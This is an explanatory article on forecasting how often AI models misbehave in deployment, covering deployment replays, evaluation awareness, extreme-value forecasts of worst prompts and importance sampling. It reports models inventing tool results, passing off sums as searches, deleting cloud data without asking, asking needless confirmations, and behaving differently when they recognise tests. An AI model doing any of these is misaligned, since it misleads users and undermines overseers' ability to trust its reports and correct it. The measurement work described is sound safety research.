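A log of failures contains a clue about how much is still missing from it. Suppose a company has logged 1,000 failures and sorted them by type, and 30 of them are the only example of their type. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new type:

number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of failures = 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%.

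To see why, imagine shuffling the log. The failure that ends up last is of a type not seen earlier in the log only if it is one of the 30, which has a probability of 3%. The next failure to arrive is in almost the same position, except that it follows 1,000 failures instead of 999. If *pᵢ* is the share of all failures that belong to type *i*, and *n* is the number logged, then

average estimate = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, and average true chance = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ.

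The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but the difference is tiny in a large log. Chance variation is a bigger problem because it typically moves a count of 30 by five or six, so the true figure could easily be 2% or 4%.

The estimate is much less stable with small samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. Three answers appear only once, so the estimated chance of a new answer is 3 in 15, or 20%, close to the assumed true value of 21%. If one of those three answers had appeared a second time in place of a repeat of the most common answer, the estimate would have dropped to 13%.

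The 3% in the example is a share of failures. If one response in 1,000 is a logged failure, about 3 responses in 100,000 should be failures of a new type. The estimate doesn't show how many new types there are or how serious they might be.

Software testers use the same formula. *STADS* (2018) describes a test that fed 63.6 million automatically generated files to an image-processing program. The program took 447 routes through its code exactly once, so the next file had about a 7 in a million chance of producing a new route. Because the program had not crashed, and a crash would have counted as something new, this was also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next file would cause a crash. An AI company could calculate a similar limit if it sorted every response in a random sample by type of behaviour, harmless or not.

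The formula assumes that the next failure comes from the same mixture as the logged ones and is independent of them. A new model version breaks this assumption, and so does one user reporting the same fault 20 times. If the log consists of user reports, the estimate applies to the next report, so it leaves out failures that users never notice, however common they are.

The definitions of the types also have to stay the same. If engineers split "wrong answer" into 50 narrower types, more types will have only one example, and the estimate will rise although the model hasn't changed. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) points out that there is no single correct way to divide failures into types. A team should therefore settle on its definitions before counting, and check how much the estimate changes under another reasonable set of definitions.

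Tools that drop or merge small clusters are unsuitable for this calculation because they remove the types with only one example. The formula would then give zero, no matter how many types remained unseen.

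## Can the rate of a failure be predicted before release?

Before release, a new model has no production traffic to sample. Companies therefore test it on prompts they already have, and they usually pick hard ones. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the results of this test with the rates they later measured in production traffic. These are three of the figures for GPT-5.1:

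| Disallowed content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 turns in production |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 29.4% | 70.4 |
| Self-harm | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% | 53.0 |

The failure rate on hard prompts was about 125 times the production rate for sexual content, 420 times for harassment and 1,300 times for self-harm, so no single conversion factor would predict production rates from hard-prompt rates. Self-harm failures were slightly more common than sexual content failures on hard prompts, but about a tenth as common in production.

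The reason is that prevalence depends on two things:

prevalence = Σ (share of traffic made up of prompts of type *i*) × (chance of failure on type *i*).

Hard prompts give information about the second factor for a few types of prompt, and none about the first. They are still useful for testing severe situations that a random sample would hardly ever include. But a worse score on hard prompts may not mean that a model is weaker, so the results need checking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, reports that the share of acceptable responses to hard prompts about hate fell from 94.3% to 86.8%. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, and its rules allow such translations.

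### Replaying past conversations

Deployment simulation uses ordinary prompts instead. OpenAI published an early form of the method in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations", and Williams and colleagues tested a more developed version in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
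2. **Regenerate.** The unreleased model writes the next response.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list.
4. **Grade and freeze.** The team adds any new kinds to the list and fixes the instructions for each grader. The share of responses that a grader flags is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. **Check.** After release, the same graders read real responses from the new model, and the team compares the results with the forecast.

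If someone asked GPT-5.2 to add up their travel expenses, for instance, the team would delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 write another.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. The researchers fixed only their GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcome, and made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

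### How good were the forecasts?

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across the three model changes, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content in production rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions from the simulation had the correct direction in 12 of these cases (92%), and those from the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

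Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties, because no model failed any of the hard prompts about extremism. That test therefore showed no change when the production rate went from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns. Counting a tie as a miss seems fair, since a company that relied on the test would have had no warning. But without extremism, the simulation's lead is much smaller, with 9 out of 10 correct against 7 out of 10 for the hard prompts. With small changes included, the simulation scores 20 out of 27 and the hard prompts score 16.

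Across all 20 behaviours and three releases, the forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates would have given about 0.87.

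A more useful number is the typical error. OpenAI gives a median factor of 1.5, which means that for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that and some much worse (all rates are per 100,000 turns):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
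| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most accurate for misstatements about tools (first row), predicting their new rate to within 5% after it more than tripled. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking (last row), which means passing off sums as web searches. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled.

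### Assuming that nothing changes

Instead of running a simulation, a company could assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would outperform this assumption, but it did not. The simulation's predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, though their average score was slightly worse.

They scored each forecast rate *p* by how unlikely it made the actual result. If graders flag *K* of *N* real responses, the penalty is

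−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*.

To test the average difference between the two methods, they recalculated it for every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the individual behaviours' differences. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real data did (*p* = 0.66), so there is no sign of an overall advantage.

This score gives common behaviours more weight, and a few of them largely decided the result. The simulation's poor forecast for made-up facts hurt its score slightly more than its good forecast for tool results helped. If made-up facts were excluded, the simulation would have the better average score. That category may be unreliable, because OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms in it. But excluding a category after seeing its result is a poor way to defend a method, and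 excluding tool results instead would make the simulation look much worse.

The simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This pattern partly follows from how the groups are defined, because a no-change forecast is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for every behaviour in the first group, and the simulation's typical error is also a factor of 1.5. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change this much. The better argument for the simulation is that a no-change forecast can never give a warning. A company that wants to know whether a behaviour's rate is about to triple may accept worse forecasts for behaviours whose rates stay the same.

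### Forecasts that changed after release

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. On April 20 they replaced them with forecasts from a more realistic simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found two mistakes that had made the simulation look better than it was. One was in the calculation for the hard prompts, and the other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

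| Forecasts | Compared with the old rates | Compared with hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | better on 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | better on 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | better on 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | better on 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| After corrections | better on 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | better on 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

The comparison with hard prompts covers only nine behaviours because the others have no hard-prompt test. To convert these scores into production rates, the researchers fitted a line to the scores and production rates of three earlier models, which is very little data.

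Williams and colleagues published all three stages and do not treat the final 0.047 as a confirmed result, because they made the corrections after seeing the data. The blinding in April prevented them from tuning the simulation to the answers. Still, a company deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which did not significantly beat either alternative.

### Where the errors came from

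A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation differs from the real service. The researchers separated these by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on the openings of its own conversations. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two parts:

forecast ÷ actual = (rate on old openings ÷ rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings ÷ actual).

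Both rates in the first bracket come from the simulation, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The second bracket compares simulated and real responses to the same kind of traffic, so it measures how faithful the simulation is. The two can partly cancel if they have opposite signs.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had matched the real service perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so at least a factor of 8 came from the simulation (21 ÷ 2.5). The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live service, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

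They can't calculate this split until the new model has traffic of its own. Before release, though, they can simulate the *current* model and compare the result with its real rate. If the simulation is off by the same factor for both models, the bias cancels in

forecast = old model's actual rate × (new model's simulated rate ÷ old model's simulated rate).

For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2's actual rate was 56.0. From these rates, the formula predicts about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, the formula is less accurate than the raw forecast. It predicts 81, while the raw forecast was 92 and the actual rate was 110.

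Changes in traffic caused less error, but the researchers think they could have reduced that error too. They had used GPT-5.2 conversations from December and January to forecast what would happen in March, and later concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have given a better forecast.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with a real user, which could make any forecast too optimistic. Williams and colleagues looked for this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read whole conversations and labelled each one as real use or a test. Graders also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored ("metagaming").

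| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The labelling model seems to have relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

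These results are good evidence that simulated conversations lack the usual signs of a test. They are weaker evidence about forecasts, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started. In an actual forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation and might detect that the earlier replies differ from its own. The last two measures also depend on the model writing that the conversation may be a test.

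### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because most of what matters is in the text. A coding agent's work is harder to replay because the agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and what it sees depends on files and servers that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

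OpenAI's solution is to have a second model write the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, and gave the second model four aids:

- the record of the original task, including any errors that occurred
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands
- a database of past tool requests and replies
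- read-only access to network services.

To check the realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time. The team had spent eight rounds improving both the simulation and GPT-5.4's judging instructions, so another judge might still find differences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports a lower rate of 42%, with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as both the judge and the model under test.

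In these coding simulations, OpenAI grades misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The simulations predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. This supports the method, although OpenAI described the agreement only in general terms.

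OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a more favourable forecast. On the same 54,218 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above and Astra received 34, a fall of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for that fall is about 30% to 69%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Evaluation awareness is harder to dismiss. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI recalculated the result using only tasks in which neither model showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. But this excludes only awareness that appeared in the written reasoning. OpenAI considers the realism test more informative, because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. Simulated continuations won 42.6% of the time in that test, but the judge was again GPT-5.6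 Sol, and Astra may detect things the older model misses.

Some of the fall in flags could also be due to the graders missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. They judge it by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models.

### Forecasts for later chat models

OpenAI has kept publishing forecasts for ChatGPT, but it has not always been able to check their accuracy. In April 2026 it forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy, and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 document that it had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what had happened.

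In the new forecasts, the harassment rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the earlier figure for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment between them. Nearly all of the apparent improvement must therefore come from the change in method.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another, as in the formula above, so that any shared bias would cancel. It predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5 (from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns) and about 40% fewer disallowed responses about mental health. It counted a change as significant if *p* was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing many behaviours, so either change could be due to chance.

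OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic to see how closely the new method's estimates matched real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for the other misbehaviours, and some of the errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because the earlier simulation missed about 95% of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

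### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers, who can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, can use public ones. WildChat contains 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by people in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of them and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last response. Their estimates of behaviour rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the conversations came from recent ChatGPT traffic. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time.

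In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models. They found that GPT-5.1 did its calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the same rate as in production, although people had written those prompts more than a year before the model existed. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

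The individual estimates are rough, with about 95% within a factor of 11 of the production rate. They were worst for six behaviours, such as misreporting what the model has completed, that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors for these at about 37 times those for the other behaviours. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that difference, because the two researchers also report an average error of only 3.6 across all the misalignment categories. WildChat contains little tool use or long-task material, and about two-thirds of the conversations in one sample had at most two user messages.

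Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. Errors grew most for concealed uncertainty, where they about tripled, which makes sense because grading it requires evidence of the model's confidence.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. They are unsure whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about a model's behaviour in high-stakes situations or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. They had checked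 OpenAI's models against production traffic but could not do this for the other companies' models.

### What a replay can't show

Old conversations contain only what people asked an old model. If a new model can control a web browser for the first time, few of the openings will include requests to do so, and the forecast will miss any faults that appear only during browser use. People also bring harder problems to a model once they find that it can handle them. The models in the GPT-5.4 study were all fairly similar, so its results don't show how well the method would work after a big jump in abilities.

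Replays can also miss problems that build up over a long conversation, because the new model writes only one response and everything before it comes from the old model. Suppose a new model flatters users a little more in each reply, and after fifty replies a user has become convinced of a false theory. A replay would include the fiftieth reply but not the effect of the 49 before it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. However, their graders labelled only the last response, so this check could not have caught problems that build up over a conversation.

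A replay also tests the model separately from the service that delivers it, so a simulation on correctly configured machines would not have revealed Anthropic's routing error. The method might have caught the flattering GPT-4o update, since flattery shows up in single responses to ordinary messages. But OpenAI would have needed a grader for sycophancy, or an audit that flagged it as a fault.

Finally, the method cannot measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Halving that limit would take a sample twice as large, at twice the cost. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing openings that are more likely to cause a failure, then correcting the estimate for that choice.

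## How can behaviours too rare to appear in a sample be estimated?

Some failures are too rare to appear in any sample that a company could afford to check. To estimate how often such a failure occurs, researchers have to either use information from responses in which nothing went wrong, or make the failure happen more often and then correct the estimate for that increase.

A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the probability that a sampled response to it shows a specified behaviour. Prevalence is the average of this probability over all the prompts that users send. Researchers have separately studied how high this probability will be for the worst of many prompts and how likely a rare output is for a single prompt.

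As with the two models that each failed 2% of questions, the same average failure rate can come from a small risk on every prompt or from a few prompts that always cause failure. In the second case, anyone who knows one of those prompts can cause the failure at will.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

In February 2025, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to forecast the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 prompts from a test on 1,000. The test can be informative even if the model never misbehaves in it, because a prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries is closer to causing trouble than one that fails once in a billion. The method has four steps:

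1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt.
2. Convert it into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. With 1,000 prompts, the highest score gets a share of 1/1,001, the second highest 2/1,001, and so on.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, *ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert that score back into a probability.

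The conversion in step 2 maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto all real numbers, so the extended line can never give a probability above 1.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million, with the other eight on a straight line between them. From the tenth prompt to the first, prompts become ten times rarer and −ln *p* shrinks by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line stays straight, each further factor of ten shrinks it by another third:

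| One prompt in … | −ln *p* | has an elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

Trying each test prompt once would almost certainly have revealed no failures. But if a service receives 100,000 such prompts, about one of them should fail at least 1 time in 60. The line also gives the share of prompts whose failure rate is above any chosen threshold. About one prompt in 2.6 million would fail at least 10% of the time.

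A small change in the data can change the forecast a lot. If the tenth-highest probability had been 1 in 100,000, −ln *p* would shrink by only a fifth at each step, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1 in 360 instead of 1 in 60.

### Why a straight line?

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three shapes as the number of values grows, under fairly general conditions and after suitable rescaling. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of exceeding *x* is

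1 − exp(−*ε*), where *ε* = e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*),

and *μ* and *β* set the location and spread. When *x* is large, *ε* is tiny and 1 − exp(−*ε*) is almost exactly *ε*. The logarithm of the chance is then −(*x* − *μ*)/*β*, which is a straight line in *x*. The scores of individual prompts inherit this straight tail if their maximum has a Gumbel distribution.

The theorem doesn't show that elicitation scores lead to the Gumbel shape rather than one of the other two. Anthropic's researchers argue for it by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls along a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes as developers add computing power. Picking the worst of more and more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so they expected a similar line.

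Even with the Gumbel shape, the line may bend at the sample sizes a test can reach. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the maximum of normally distributed scores approaches a Gumbel distribution, but the tail of the normal distribution is curved on this plot.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

To test the method, the Anthropic researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that each of four versions of Claude would reply with one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the model's probabilities for its tokens. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The longest forecasts therefore covered 900 times as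 many prompts as the sample they were based on.

The average forecast was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to about 1.3 with 1,000. Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 1.7 average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

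A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. The difference in error between the two methods was larger when the researchers forecast what share of prompts would exceed a threshold that no test prompt had reached. The straight line was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the normal distribution by 3.3 to 4.0.

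The probability of one fixed sentence doesn't account for other ways of giving the same harmful information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, but many of the failures were common enough to appear in a few hundred tries. In 75% of cases, the researchers correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

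They also tried a less adversarial setting, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The 100,000 prompts gave the model different jobs and personalities. The average error was just 0.06 orders of magnitude, though a choice between two written options may not show what a model would do when it can act freely.

The study's forecasts extended across at most three orders of magnitude, because checking one at the scale of a real service would take millions or billions of prompts. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude.

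### Forecasts that are too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum showed mathematically that the method is usually biased towards over-prediction. It places the highest of 1,000 scores at a rarity of 1 in 1,001, but the true rarity of that score varies from sample to sample, with a typical value (the geometric mean) of about 1 in 1,780. For the tenth-highest score, the gap is only about 5%. The line therefore tends to rise too steeply. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), the conference version of the paper, they call this the safer direction to err.

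The bias can reverse if the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. In the worked example, suppose that one prompt in 100,000 contains unusual formatting that makes the model fail half the time. A test on 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including one, while a service with a million prompts will receive about ten. The straight line predicts that the worst of the million will fail about 1 time in 15, but about ten of them will fail half the time. Fitting the line more carefully wouldn't help, because the ordinary prompts contain no information about the unusual ones.

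Something similar seems to happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic and calculated the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although it covered a set of prompts only eight times as large as the test set.

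Anthropic's forecasts, by contrast, were too high about two-thirds of the time. This may be because a single model wrote all of Anthropic's prompts on each topic from the same instructions, whereas WildChat's users wrote about whatever they liked. If so, Anthropic's accuracy figures probably overstate how accurate its forecasts would be on real traffic.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, make the forecast, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so their main method blocks any part of an update meant to raise a prompt's risk.

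They tried this on a game in which a model must keep a password secret and the most effective attacks are usually missing from the test set. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The risk score was based only on the first token of each reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later. When they checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model, the original version had leaked the password 388 times and the trained version never had. On the toxic WildChat prompts, where the aim was to change the model as little as possible, the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2. They trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models have.

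### Making a rare output common

These forecasts need an elicitation probability for each test prompt, which is hard to measure when the failure could take many forms. In a related problem, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) kept the model's response to each prompt fixed and estimated how often a random prompt would produce a given token. Several later papers instead fix the prompt and estimate how often random sampling from the model leads to failure.

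*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, shows how much those choices matter. The open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token, and to 74% of them at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling.

Plain sampling is an expensive way to measure such probabilities. With *n* samples, the standard error as a fraction of the true probability *p* is

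√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)).

For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, reducing the relative standard error to 10% takes about 10 million samples, which will contain around 100 failures, give or take 10.

Importance sampling draws responses from a different model, the *proposal*, that fails more often. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the model under test (the target) writes response *x*, let *Q*(*x*) be the same probability for the proposal, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

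*p* = Σ *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

The second sum is an average over responses from the proposal, with each failure weighted by *w* = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). If the proposal is 10,000 times as likely as the target to produce a certain harmful answer, each copy of that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of samples. It is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the target can.

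Suppose 10% of samples from a proposal distribution are failures, and the proposal raises the probability of every failure by the same factor. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, so the only uncertainty comes from the number of failures sampled. The relative standard error is √(0.9/(0.1*n*)), which falls to 10% at 900 samples.

A proposal that produced only failures, in the right proportions, would give the exact answer from a single sample. But each of its weights would equal *p*, so calculating them would require already knowing the answer.

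### How bad weights ruin the estimate

Real proposals don't raise the probability of every failure equally. Suppose the 1 in 100,000 consists of two kinds of failure that are equally likely under the target, but the proposal produces one of them far more often:

| | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt harmful answer | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.00005 |
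| Subtle harmful answer | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |

About 99% of the time, a sample of 900 will contain roughly 90 blunt answers and no subtle ones. The estimate will then be close to 1 in 200,000, half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. In the other 1% of samples, a single subtle answer adds 0.5/900 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,800, more than 50 times too high. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but a company that runs the test once will almost always get a figure that is too low. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true rate would take about 2.5 million samples.

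Long responses make this worse, because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the target gives each token of a 300-token answer a probability only 5% lower than the proposal does, the weight is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 5 million. Small differences in wording can therefore change the weight enormously.

### Proposals made from unsafe models

Angell and colleagues build the proposal by altering the target's internal activations, the numbers it passes from layer to layer, so that it refuses less often. They then bring the altered model closer to the target by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching back to the target after the first part of the response. Mixing ensures that the proposal can write anything the target can. After the switch, every ratio is exactly 1, so the rest of the response adds nothing to the spread of the weights. They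 choose the strength of the alteration, the amount of mixing and the switching point by searching on a tenth of the requests.

On the 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models, Angell and colleagues' estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with plain-sampling estimates from 10,000. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. On 20 leading questions that invited flattery, a milder kind of failure, the method was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where flattery was rarest.

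These comparisons don't test the method on very rare failures. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is expected only once in 10,000 plain samples, so the benchmark is unreliable at that level. Angell and colleagues also excluded from the comparison any request for which plain sampling had found no failures. Some of their estimates are far below 1 in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion for the model Phi-4, and no practical amount of plain sampling could confirm them.

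They also found that an estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to a slightly different one. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. Estimates for 30% of the reworded requests did predict the worst cases among the other 70%. But this was an easy test, because the split was random and probably put rewordings of the same requests in both parts.

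### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sampled response), Pernice and Aranguri describe a way to estimate, without using weights, how often a model complies with a harmful request. They blend the model with a version that has lost its tendency to refuse, measure how often the blend complies, and repeat this with increasing shares of the original model. They found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls along a roughly straight line as the original's share increases. For example, if a blend with 60% of the original complies 10% of the time and a blend with 70% complies 1% of the time, extending the line to 100% gives an estimated rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model.

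They tested this on a small open-weight model, Qwen 3 4B, with requests it had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to tell which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it beat importance sampling.

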